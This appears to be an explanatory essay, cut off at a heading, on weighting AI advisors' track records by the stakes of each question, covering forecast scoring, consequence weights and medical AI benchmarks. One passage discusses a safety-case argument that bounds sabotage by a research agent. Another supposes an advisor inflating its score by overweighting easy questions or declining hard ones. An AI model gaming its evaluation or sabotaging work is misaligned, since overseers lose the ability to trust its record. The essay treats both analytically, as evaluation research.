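# Stake-weighted scoring and stakes-matched track records for AI advisors

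## Why a good average record can mislead when stakes differ

An AI advisor is an AI system whose answers or forecasts people use to make decisions, such as a chatbot that a doctor asks about a drug interaction or an automated service that sells probability forecasts to investors. The advisor's track record is the set of its past answers, each compared with what turned out to be true. People usually reduce this record to an average over all the questions and rely on the advisor more when the average is good. But questions differ in their stakes, meaning how much worse things go if a decision rests on a wrong answer instead of a right one, and a plain average ignores this difference.

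A track record can account for stakes in two ways. Stake-weighted scoring counts each past question in proportion to how consequential it was. A stakes-matched track record includes only questions about as consequential as the current one. Most methods for either come from other fields, including forecast evaluation, medical testing and safety engineering.

### Scoring a forecast

A question can enter a track record only once it resolves, meaning it has a settled answer against which to score the advice. The usual measure for advice given as a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An advisor who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry.

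The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's real belief gives the best expected score. If the advisor believes there is an 80 percent chance of rain, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty of rain gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse, and forecasting 60 percent also gives 0.20.

Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the right side of 50 percent, lacks this property. Forecasts of 51 percent and 99 percent earn the same credit, so a forecaster who believes one loses nothing by stating the other. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

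They also warn about calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In their example, one of 100 cardinals will be elected pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred does become pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5 percent to everyone else. This forecast is less well calibrated, because one in five front-runners won rather than one in ten, but it is more useful. It also has the better Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, where lower is better.

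### Where the average goes wrong

Even a proper score can mislead when it is averaged over unlike questions. If a forecaster knows only how often a kind of event happens (the base rate b) and always gives that as the probability, the expected Brier score is b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for an event with a base rate of 5 percent.

Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about rare events and 50 coin-flip questions, where lower scores are better. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly and scores 0 on them, but can do no better than 0.25 on the coin flips, for an average of 0.125. A rival has no insight into the rare events and scores 0.0475 on them, but has some skill at the coin flips and scores 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. The rival looks clearly better on average, even though only the first forecaster can foresee the rare events.

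Perfect foresight on a rare-event question can improve the score by at most 0.0475, while on a coin flip it can improve the score by 0.25, about five times as much. An unweighted average therefore gives more weight to questions that were more uncertain at the outset, regardless of how much harm an error would do. If the coin flips are football matches and the rare events are dam failures, an advisor who is better at predicting football can have a better average than one who is better at predicting dam failures, even though the second is the better choice for someone who lives below a dam.

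The example from Paleka and colleagues is about base rates and does not address stakes. Rare events are often high-stakes, but not always, and averages can mislead even when every question is equally uncertain. If ten of 1,000 yes-or-no questions matter greatly, an advisor that gets only those ten wrong is 99 percent accurate. An advisor whose ten mistakes are all on trivial questions has the same accuracy. If the record contains no high-stakes questions, even an advisor with a perfect average is untested on them.

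If an advisor were equally good at high-stakes and low-stakes questions, a plain average would be a fair guide to both. The reason to use more elaborate scoring is that we suspect skill varies with stakes, or at least don't know whether it does.

### The setting in which an average is enough

For some uses, an average record is enough. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a low-stakes setting, in which any small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this using ρ, a bound on how much any single decision can change the outcome, and k, the latency, or number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain the system on its mistakes. Stakes are low when ρk is small relative to the total value at stake. With a perfect training objective, a system that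 developers keep retraining can then come within a constant multiple of ρk√T of the total that an ideal system would achieve over T decisions. The average shortfall per decision is then at most a constant multiple of ρk/√T, so with a hundred times as many decisions, this bound falls to a tenth.

The average is adequate in a low-stakes setting because no single error is ruinous and errors lead to correction before many more accumulate. Christiano was writing about training AI systems, not judging their records, but the reasoning carries over to advice fairly directly. A driver who asks an AI advisor every morning which of two routes to take is in this setting. A wrong answer adds ten minutes to the trip, and after a few bad weeks the driver can switch to another advisor. The total loss is roughly the number of errors times the small loss from each, which the average record predicts well. An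 official who asks once whether to evacuate a town is not in this setting, because there may be no later decisions over which a mistake could average out.

Buhl and colleagues show how much work it takes to stay inside the low-stakes setting on purpose. They examine a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. In the agent's training, two AI systems debate an answer in front of a judge, with rewards that should make honesty the winning strategy. If all goes well, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε of cases.

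Such a bound, like an average record, does not show which cases go wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error is the worst possible and design the deployment so that a few such errors do no great harm. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper, which has to pass repeated checks. The developers then reset the data centre. They argue that sabotaging the research would require some number Z of bad actions, more than an agent with error rate ε can commit in one run.

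The same error rate can carry very different risks, depending on how many bad moves sabotage requires. A hypothetical agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1 percent will make one bad move on average. If sabotage requires 50 bad moves, the risk is small. If it requires only one, and errors are independent, the chance of disaster is about 63 percent.

Buhl and colleagues explicitly limit their argument to low-stakes contexts. When stakes are high, the claim that the system can do no unacceptable harm at its error rate fails by definition. The claim that the error rate will hold steady also fails, because developers can no longer safely wait for mistakes and retrain. They think the low-stakes condition probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. One of their hopes for extending the argument is that human judges may err less often where an error would be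 severe, so that the mistakes that slip through are mostly harmless, but they claim only that this is plausible. A track record could test whether an AI advisor also errs less often when the stakes are higher, provided that someone had recorded the stakes of each question.

### How good AI forecasters are now

People have good reason to want to rely on AI advisors, because the best AI forecasters now do about as well as the best humans on forecasting tournament questions.

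Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a series of tournaments that compare AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the latest round, reported on 1 December (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. An average also does not show how results varied across questions. In the spring round, the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the two teams came out nearly even because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

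The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top one, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. Both comparisons use events that had not yet happened when the systems made their forecasts, so they avoid the leaked answers that can spoil tests on past events.

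The institute concedes that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so is hardly neutral, raises two objections in *Not So Fast*. The first is that the superforecasters behind the human baseline worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little. Results from Metaculus answer much of this objection, since Metaculus recruits professionals afresh for its tournaments and the gap has closed there too. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as a place where professionals still led by a large margin, but the 2026 results no longer show such a lead.

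Good Judgment's other objection is harder to dismiss. It argues that decision-makers' questions tend to involve novel geopolitical situations, emerging risks and sparse data, unlike a benchmark question such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. The same objection could apply to Metaculus, whose own examples of typical spring questions are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Such questions matter a good deal to some people, but a good score on them does not show how an advisor would do on a question about war or an epidemic.

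Opinion among forecasters has still shifted. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew a judgement made a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. At the time of the withdrawal, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition that was still running. De Neufville now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

Low prices also make AI advisors attractive. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) describes asking an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a 7 percent chance, while a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. The post estimates that a human team would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. At $8 a question, people will ask about nearly everything, including subjects on which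 nobody has tested the advisor.

Astral Codex Ten gives an example of this problem. Two AI forecasters put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1 percent and 2.2 percent. The author, whose movement had staked its money and energy on such a treaty, set the numbers aside, arguing that AI forecasters have a solid record on simple questions about the next election or the next year's wars but much less of one on long-term or strange events. Astral Codex Ten admits that dismissing the forecasts looks bad. Doing so may still be correct, and a thousand more election forecasts would do little to show whether it is.

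### Weighting and matching

Stake-weighted scoring keeps the whole record and changes how much each question counts. Every question i gets a consequence weight wᵢ, a number that reflects its stakes, and the stake-weighted score is Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ, where sᵢ is the advisor's score on that question. In the test with 50 coin flips and 50 rare events, give each coin flip a weight of 1 and each rare event a weight of w. The forecaster who is perfect on rare events now scores 0.25/(1 + w), and the rival scores (0.15 + 0.0475w)/(1 + w). The ranking flips once w passes about 2.1. At a weight of 10 the scores are 0.023 and 0.057, and the contest is no longer close. Since so small a weight can reverse the verdict, a great deal depends on how people set the weights. (In blockchain systems "stake-weighted" means something else, namely that a participant's influence grows with the amount of cryptocurrency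 that the participant has committed.)

A stakes-matched record leaves out minor questions altogether. The decision-maker picks a stakes band, which is a range of consequence weights treated as comparable, and looks only at how the advisor did on questions within it. The official with a town to evacuate might count earlier flood and wildfire warnings but not football predictions. The weights can be less precise than in stake-weighted scoring because they only need to sort questions into bands. Matching also shows when an advisor has no record at the relevant stakes, which weighting can miss. If a record consists of a thousand equally minor questions, their weights cancel out of the formula and the stake-weighted score equals the ordinary average, whereas matching gives no score for a high-stakes band. However, matching leaves less evidence to judge the advisor by, because it discards most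 of the record and consequential questions are already scarce.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argued that good evaluation of AI systems would benefit from a longer history of their use on important real-world questions, including which questions they got right. It is unclear whether any AI advisor now in use has a stake-weighted or stakes-matched record. In its account of the spring tournament, Metaculus describes ranking the bots by the sum of their scores across questions and mentions no weighting by stakes.

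## Working out how much a question matters

A question matters because somebody will act on the answer, so its consequence weight has to come from the decision that depends on it. *Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) gives an example in which the chance of rain is 30 percent, carrying an umbrella costs $5 in inconvenience whatever the weather, and getting caught in the rain without one costs $50. With no forecast, it is best to take the umbrella, because leaving it at home costs 0.3 × $50 = $15 on average.

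Now suppose an advisor answers "rain" or "dry" and the person follows the answer. If the advisor wrongly says "dry", the person pays $50 instead of $5, a loss of $45. If the advisor wrongly says "rain", the person carries the umbrella for nothing and loses $5. On average, a wrong answer costs 0.3 × $45 + 0.7 × $5 = $17 more than a right one.

The same steps work for any yes-or-no question. List the available actions and the possible outcomes, put a price on each combination, and find the best action for each outcome. Let M be the loss from acting on a mistaken no, F the loss from acting on a mistaken yes, and p the probability of yes before anyone consults the advisor. Let r be the chance that the choice turns on the answer, meaning that the person would do one thing after a yes and another after a no. The consequence weight is then

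w = r × [p × M + (1 − p) × F].

The formula uses the probability p and not the actual outcome, because weights that depend on what happened can reward dishonest forecasts.

### The value of information

Decision analysts already have a quantity much like this one, the expected value of perfect information. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define it as

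EVPI = E[maxₐ NB(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)],

where θ stands for the unknown facts, a for an action, NB(a, θ) for the net benefit of that action if the facts are θ, and E for an average over what the facts might be. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the truth before choosing. The second is the best average result for someone who has to choose without it. With an umbrella the two results are costs of $1.50 and $5, so a perfect forecast is worth $3.50.

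That is far less than $17, because the value of information compares a right answer with no answer, while the consequence weight compares a right answer with a wrong one. With two actions and two outcomes, the value of perfect information is the smaller of p × M and (1 − p) × F, which are $13.50 and $3.50 here. If the person always follows the advisor, the consequence weight is the sum of the two. The larger amount, $13.50, is how much worse off the person is with an advisor who is always wrong than with no advisor.

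The difference matters most where people already have a safe default. Good advice can add little to it, but bad advice can do a lot of damage by leading them to abandon it. Someone deciding whether to pay for advice needs the value of information, but the weight is the better measure for judging whether to trust an advisor, since it includes the harm that misplaced trust can do.

Jackson and colleagues also define a value for learning one unknown while the others stay uncertain, which is usually the situation of someone with a single question. They define another for imperfect evidence, such as a study of limited size. To estimate the value of perfect information, they simulate many possible states of the world, calculate how much better the best choice would do than the current choice in each one, and average the differences.

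### Three questions worked through

A shopper asks whether a cheap charger will fit an old phone, and there is a 60 percent chance that it will. Buying it wastes $10 on return postage if it doesn't fit, and passing it up means paying $5 more for another brand if it does.

A manufacturer asks an AI advisor whether a suspected fault in its heaters is real. There is a 10 percent chance that it is. A recall costs $2 million. If the fault is real and there is no recall, fires will do $30 million of damage, so wrongly answering no costs $28 million more than answering correctly. There is an even chance that a regulator will order the recall whatever the advisor says.

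A government wants to know whether a forest contains a plant with a valuable medical use. There is a 20 percent chance that it does. Clearing the forest for farmland is worth $100 million and cannot be undone. Preserving it is worth $300 million if the plant is there and $20 million if it is not.

| Question | Chance of yes | Loss from a mistaken yes | Loss from a mistaken no | Chance the choice turns on the answer | Consequence weight | Value of a perfect answer |
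|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the charger fit? | 60% | $10 | $5 | 100% | $7 | $3 |
| Is the fault real? | 10% | $2 million | $28 million | 50% | $2.3 million | $0.9 million |
| Is the plant there? | 20% | $80 million | $200 million | 100% | $104 million | $40 million |

In a stake-weighted score, the recall question would count as much as about 330,000 charger questions. When weights are this unequal, a record contains much less evidence than its length suggests.

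### Grave subjects with little weight

A question's weight depends on the decision someone will base on the answer. If a retired teacher asks an AI advisor whether two nuclear powers will go to war within ten years, but would live in the same house and keep the same savings whatever the answer, r is zero and so is the weight. If a ministry asks the same thing to decide how much food to stockpile, the question could outweigh everything else in the record. For a public record that serves many users, the natural weight is the sum over everyone who would act on the answer, much as Jackson and colleagues multiply a benefit per person by the number of people affected.

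In their own example, a health authority will adopt an air pollution policy only if it averts more than 500 strokes a year. Under their model, halving traffic emissions would avert an expected 375, with a plausible range of about 120 to 800, so the authority would not act on present knowledge. Learning that the true number was 150 would leave that decision unchanged, so the information would have no value. If the true number were 700, the authority would adopt the policy, and the information would be worth 200 averted strokes a year, the excess over the threshold.

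A fact can easily seem important without affecting the choice. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the planning benchmark Ask2Decide in which a planner chooses a blend of ingredients for candy. Today's price for glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price, so a planner loses nothing by not asking about it. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so Tang and colleagues call it relevant. Where they can, they pair each relevant fact with a "twin", a fact of the same form about another object that leaves the best plan unchanged.

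By one person's estimate, many questions on forecasting platforms are of little use for making decisions. In *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions*, Sempere (2021) rated a random sample of 200 questions on how close they came to influencing a decision, how well they suited forecasters, and how much was at stake, then multiplied the three ratings. Most did not directly influence decisions. Some were too narrow, such as the winning time in the women's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Others, such as whether Israel would recognize Palestine by 2070, concerned events so large that Sempere thought readers could do almost nothing about them.

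Multiplying the ratings has the same effect as r in the formula, since a question with no bearing on decisions scores zero no matter how serious its subject is. Sempere admits the method is crude. A question rated 3 for relevance and 1 for scope gets the same product as one rated 1 for relevance and 3 for scope, though the first may well be worth more.

### What the simple formula leaves out

Only clearing the forest is irreversible, although the table treats both errors as final. Suppose a survey next year will settle whether the plant is there, and a year's delay costs $8 million in lost farm income. A mistaken yes now costs $8 million, because the government can still clear the forest after the survey. A mistaken no still costs $200 million. The weight drops to $46.4 million, of which $40 million comes from the irreversible error. Because waiting is such a good default, the value of a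 perfect answer drops much further, to $6.4 million, and an advisor could do about six times as much harm as good.

Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate commitment. In this example, waiting is worth $133.6 million on average and clearing at once is worth $100 million, so the quasi-option value is $33.6 million. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that in an all-or-nothing choice like this one, quasi-option value cannot exceed the value of information, which was $40 million before the government had the option of waiting.

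Irreversibility comes in degrees, since a cleared forest may grow back with a different ecology. Waiting can also do irreversible damage. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where warming continues while governments wait for better science. Estimating quasi-option value isn't always worth the effort. The OECD cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than ordinary disputes about what the forests were worth. An analyst with limited time should probably get the basic losses right first.

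A right answer can also cause harm. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) argues that more information can be damaging where beliefs themselves can trigger an irreversible collapse. A bank run would be an example. An advisor who correctly reports that the bank is weak may start the run, and a formula that compares right answers with wrong ones leaves out that loss.

Harm to third parties is easier to include, but someone has to remember to do it. Suppose that only $5 million of the $30 million in fire damage would fall on the heater manufacturer. If it counted only its own costs, it would put the weight at about $1 million instead of $2.3 million, and without advice it would not recall the heaters. Some harms have to be converted into money first. Jackson and colleagues mention that NICE, which assesses treatments for the British health service, values each year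 of life in full health at about £20,000 to £30,000. People can dispute that figure, but it has the advantage that the advisor did not choose it.

Chains of decisions are harder, because the weight of one question depends on what else the decision-maker knows or will find out. Ask2Decide measures this weight as regret, the loss that the safest plan can still incur when the planner does not know whether a fact holds. In a task about scheduling shared rides, one fact is that a vehicle must return by 10:00, not 11:40. Its regret is 0.353 when the planner knows only the records, but 0.007 when the planner also knows all the other hidden facts. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, regret rises from zero to 0.141 with the same added knowledge. Weighing each question separately and adding up the results would misjudge both facts.

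The problem gets worse over time because later decisions can depend on the first answer. If an advisor wrongly says that a well is clean, the owner may cancel the tests that would have exposed the mistake. The question's weight should include every later decision that depends on the answer. Analysts handle this by drawing the decisions and chance events as a tree and working backwards from the last choice. This is practical for a handful of steps but not for a whole career of advice.

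Some losses are too large or too disputed to price. If someone values a catastrophe at a quadrillion dollars, one question about it will outweigh the rest of the record. Tang and colleagues avoid this by capping losses at 1, the score for a plan that cannot be carried out. Their regret measure also doesn't require probabilities, which helps when nobody agrees on them.

Another way is to measure the damage from acting on a wrong answer in a unit other than money. The CIA's *Value for Information* describes a simulation in which an American planner allocates forces based on an estimate of Soviet missile numbers that is wrong by a chosen percentage, so that the effect of the error can be examined.

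### Exact weights or a few bands

These inputs are rough, so a weight of $2.3 million looks more exact than it is. The alternative is to sort questions into a few ordered stakes bands, for example with boundaries at $100, $10,000, $1 million and $100 million. Clinical severity scales work this way. The recall question falls between $1 million and $100 million whether or not the manufacturer counts other people's losses, so the dispute over counting them no longer affects the result. A top band can also hold catastrophes that nobody is willing to price.

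Bands work worst near their boundaries. The forest question is worth more than $100 million without the survey and less than that with it, so it changes bands even though its weight only about halves. Meanwhile, questions worth $2 million and $90 million fall in the same band. Bands are enough for a stakes-matched record, but a stake-weighted score still needs a number for each band. Deciding whether those numbers should be 1, 10 and 100 or 1, 100 and 10,000 brings back much of the argument that the bands were supposed to settle.

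### Who sets the weights, and when

The user knows most about the decision, including the alternatives and whether the answer could change anything. But users may ignore harm to others, and few will fill in a table of losses before asking a minor question. An independent panel can consider harm more broadly, though it has to guess at the user's plans.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such guesses are unreliable. The researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI risk, and wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews. They measured each question's value by how much a person expected the answer to shift their belief about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. To narrow the list, they asked colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well to stand in for those experts. The experts did not find the stand-ins' choices more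 informative than other questions, and they gave their second-highest score to a question drawn at random from the bottom half of the preliminary ranking.

The study also shows that deliberate effort can produce more useful questions. Eight superforecasters judged that, among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms. However, this measures how much the answers would change beliefs, and a large change in someone's beliefs about extinction may not change anything they do.

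An AI system could rate every question at almost no cost, but models have so far been mediocre at finding the questions that matter. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models write subquestions for 293 prediction-market questions, and scored the subquestions by how far the market price moved around the time their answers came out. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. Scores rose steeply with general ability (a correlation of 0.90), so newer models should do better.

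Tang and colleagues' results, from November 2026, are not much more encouraging. Four frontier models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the hidden facts that changed the best plan, and 32 to 41 percent of those that did not. Both benchmarks test whether a model can generate the right question. Rating the importance of a question that someone has already asked, with the available actions written down, should be easier.

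The model also needs the right instructions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to favour questions on which more research would change the forecast, and to mark down those whose answers may not be known in time. Neither criterion concerns what anyone would do with the answer. It might be better for the user to state the options and how likely the answer is to affect the choice, for a panel to set standard prices for common harms, and for an AI system to do the arithmetic.

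Whoever sets the weight should do so when the user asks the question, before seeing the advisor's answer. Once the outcome is known, the worse it was, the more important the question will seem to have been.

The advisor itself is the worst choice to decide how much each question matters, because it can improve its score by giving more weight to the questions it finds easy. Suppose it answers ten questions honestly. It is nearly certain on five, with an expected Brier score of 0.01 on each, and the other five are coin flips, with an expected score of 0.25 on each. With equal weights, its average is 0.13. If it can declare the first five ten times as important, its average falls to about 0.03, though none of its forecasts has improved.

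An advisor can influence how much a question counts even if it doesn't set the weights. If it can decline questions, it can in effect give the difficult ones a weight of zero. If a panel reads its answers before setting the weights, a reassuring answer may persuade the panel that little was at stake. Some influence is welcome, as when an advisor suggests renting a machine before buying one, so that a mistake in its advice would cost less. If the weight is fixed before the advisor answers, the advisor can give such advice without changing how much the question counts.

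### When raters disagree

Even raters with nothing to gain will disagree, often by large factors. McCaslin and colleagues found that people within each group valued the same question very differently, and that for every question at least one person thought the answer would tell them little or nothing. Among the questions resolving by 2030, both groups ranked first a question about AI systems shutting many people out of voting, banking or the internet, partly because of one very favourable rating.

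The method used to combine such ratings can greatly change the result. If three raters put a flood question at $1 million, $10 million and $1 billion, the median is $10 million, the geometric mean about $22 million and the ordinary average $337 million. McCaslin and colleagues used the ordinary average, reasoning that an apparent outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. To check the result, they rescaled each person's ratings, in case some people gave higher or more widely spread numbers than others, and resampled the ratings many times to see how often one question still scored higher than another.

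For a track record, computing the score separately under each rater's weights is more useful than averaging the weights, because averaging hides the raters' disagreement. That disagreement matters only if it changes which forecaster ranks higher. In the earlier test with 50 coin flips and 50 rare events, the ranking reverses when a rare event counts about 2.1 times as much as a coin flip. Two raters who set that ratio at 3 and 300 would therefore choose the same forecaster despite differing a hundredfold, while two who set it at 1 and 4 would choose different forecasters.

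It also helps to ask raters to estimate each part of the weight separately. Two raters who disagree about the cost of a recall can check invoices. If they disagree about what a species is worth, more data may not help, and the honest course is to publish both scores.

### The objection that weights are too subjective

Designers of composite indexes, which combine many measures into one number, have long argued about how to weight those measures. In *Weighting methods*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's research centre, Kovacic warns that weights can change scores and ranks significantly, that interested parties may disagree about them, and that no scheme suits every case. A sceptic could conclude that it is better to count every question equally and let readers decide how much each one matters.

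The usual reply is that equal weighting is also a form of weighting. *Weights*, a guide to index construction, points out that equal weights imply that every variable is equally important, and that weighting single indicators equally gives larger groups of indicators more weight. Similarly, if an advisor's track record has 900 questions about sport and 100 about floods, a plain average gives sport 90% of the total weight, although nobody decided that it should.

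This shows that equal weighting is a choice, but it may still be a good one. *An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators* (2012) compared explicit weighting schemes for an index of economic well-being and found that the index's original weights did best. But those weights were controversial, and a move to equal weights eased the dispute. The paper concluded that equal weights were still the least objectionable. An advisor's critics and supporters might also accept equal weights more readily than any others, and nobody can adjust them to favour the advisor.

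The objection is weaker for advice than for an index of well-being, because many of the losses are matters of fact, such as the cost of a recall or a return parcel. Its strength also depends on how much the stakes differ. When one question matters 330,000 times as much as another, raters who are typically wrong by a factor of ten still give weights far closer to the truth than equal weights are. The same raters would add more error than they removed if the stakes differed only by a factor of two or three, and it would be better to count those questions equally.

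## Severity weights in tests of medical and other AI advice

Several recent tests of AI systems, most of them medical, already weight some errors more heavily than others. Typically, experts sort possible errors into a few levels of severity, and the evaluators give each level a numerical weight. This is cruder than working out the losses in each decision, but practical for thousands of answers.

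### How NOHARM scores an answer

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built the most detailed of these tests, which they revised in 2026. They based its 100 cases on real requests for advice that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered details to protect the patients. Each case also has ten variants, with changes that should not affect the advice, making 1,100 tasks in all.

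Eight language models suggested actions a doctor might take in each case, both good and bad, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Physicians checked the suggestions and merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 options, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every option from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefit to the patient outweighed its expected harm. They did not consider financial costs or effects on the health system.

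On this scale, the direction from the midpoint of 5 gives the kind of error that is possible, and the distance gives its severity.

| Rating | Possible error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving the action out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving the action out | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | None, because the balance is uncertain | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild | 1 |
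| 2 | Recommending the action | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending the action | Severe | 24 |

An AI grader matches the recommendations in a written answer to the rated options. It agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. Precision is the share, by weight, of the matched recommendations that experts consider appropriate. Recall is the share, by weight, of the appropriate options that the answer includes, with half credit for partial matches. The main result is the severity-weighted F1 score,

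F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only when both parts are high.

Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions: one rated 9, with a weight of 24; two rated 8, with a weight of 8 each; and four rated 7, with a weight of 1 each. The total weight is 44. The first answer includes everything except the action rated 9, so its recall is 20/44, or 45 percent. The second includes only that action and one of those rated 8, so its recall is 32/44, or 73 percent. If neither answer recommends anything inappropriate, their F1 scores are 0.63 and 0.84. With equal weights, the scores would be 0.92 and 0.44, so the first answer would score higher despite leaving out the most important action.

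### Weights chosen for stable rankings

One severe error in NOHARM weighs as much as three moderate errors or 24 mild ones. To set these ratios, Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and measured how much the ranking of AI systems changed between each combination and its neighbours. They chose the lowest weights that reached a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.95, meaning that about one pair of systems in 40 changed order. They did not base the ratios on patients' losses, such as years of life or days in hospital.

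With this method, slightly different weight ratios give nearly the same ranking, so there is little reason to argue over small differences. But a stable ranking is not evidence that the weights are right, because rankings also become stable when one level of severity almost entirely determines the score. As the weight on severe errors grows, the score comes to depend on those errors alone, and a further increase changes nothing. A search for stability could therefore favour high weights regardless of patients' actual losses. Choosing the lowest weights that pass the threshold limits this tendency, though the threshold itself is a convention.

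The real ratios could be far larger. If a mild error causes a week of discomfort and a severe one shortens a patient's life by ten years, the severe error is 520 times as bad, even if the week of discomfort is counted as a week of life lost. Comparing neighbouring weights would not reassure someone who believes in a ratio like that.

The search also used the systems' own results, although fixing weights before seeing any answers is generally safer. The risk of favouritism is probably small here, because the criterion was stability, not the rank of any particular system. The larger limitation is that such weights are suitable for ranking the systems but not for estimating how much harm a system would do. A hospital deciding whether an AI advisor's benefits justified its risks would need weights based on losses.

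Some of the main findings do not depend on the weights, because they are counts of cases with a severe error. Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent language models and four medical AI tools that look up sources before answering. Following a system's advice to the letter could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. The four medical tools had the lowest rates.

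Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. A test that penalized only harmful recommendations would not count them, and would give a perfect score to an advisor that never recommended anything.

### Do the weights change the ranking?

Wu and colleagues do not report NOHARM's ranking with equal weights. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a test of fairness, compares weighted and unweighted scores. Most of its twelve datasets measure whether an AI system's answers change when only a person's gender, ethnicity or age changes. The six datasets on medicine, law, hiring and mental health have a weight of 3. Those on education, film recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and those on news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1. The overall score is the weighted average.

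Mekky and colleagues conclude that weighting substantially changes the ranking of the eight systems they tested. But their unweighted scores are not the plain averages of the twelve results printed beside them, and they give no other formula. Using the plain averages leads to a different conclusion.

| System | Published unweighted score | Plain average of the twelve results | Published weighted score |
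|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.6 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.3 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA 3B | 36.9 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA 1B | 22.9 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| LLaMA 8B | 38.2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |

Weighting moves GPT-4.1 from second place in the published unweighted scores to fifth, but GPT-4.1 is already fifth in the plain averages. Compared with those averages, weighting swaps only two neighbouring pairs, o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini and the smallest LLaMA model with the largest. The LLaMA swap is within rounding error.

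The effect is small partly because half of the datasets are in the top tier. Those six datasets make up 50 percent of the total under equal weights and only 67 percent under weights of 3, 2 and 1. The first swap still reflects a real difference, since o4-mini averaged 64 percent on the severe tier, compared with 54 percent for the other three closed models, but did worse than they did on both lower tiers. These systems are now old, but their results show that performance can vary with stakes.

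HALF also weights whole fields rather than individual questions, so a trivial medical question counts three times as much as any question to a general chatbot. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and would move translation to the top tier if a hospital used it to translate instructions for patients.

### When a scheme is too flat to matter

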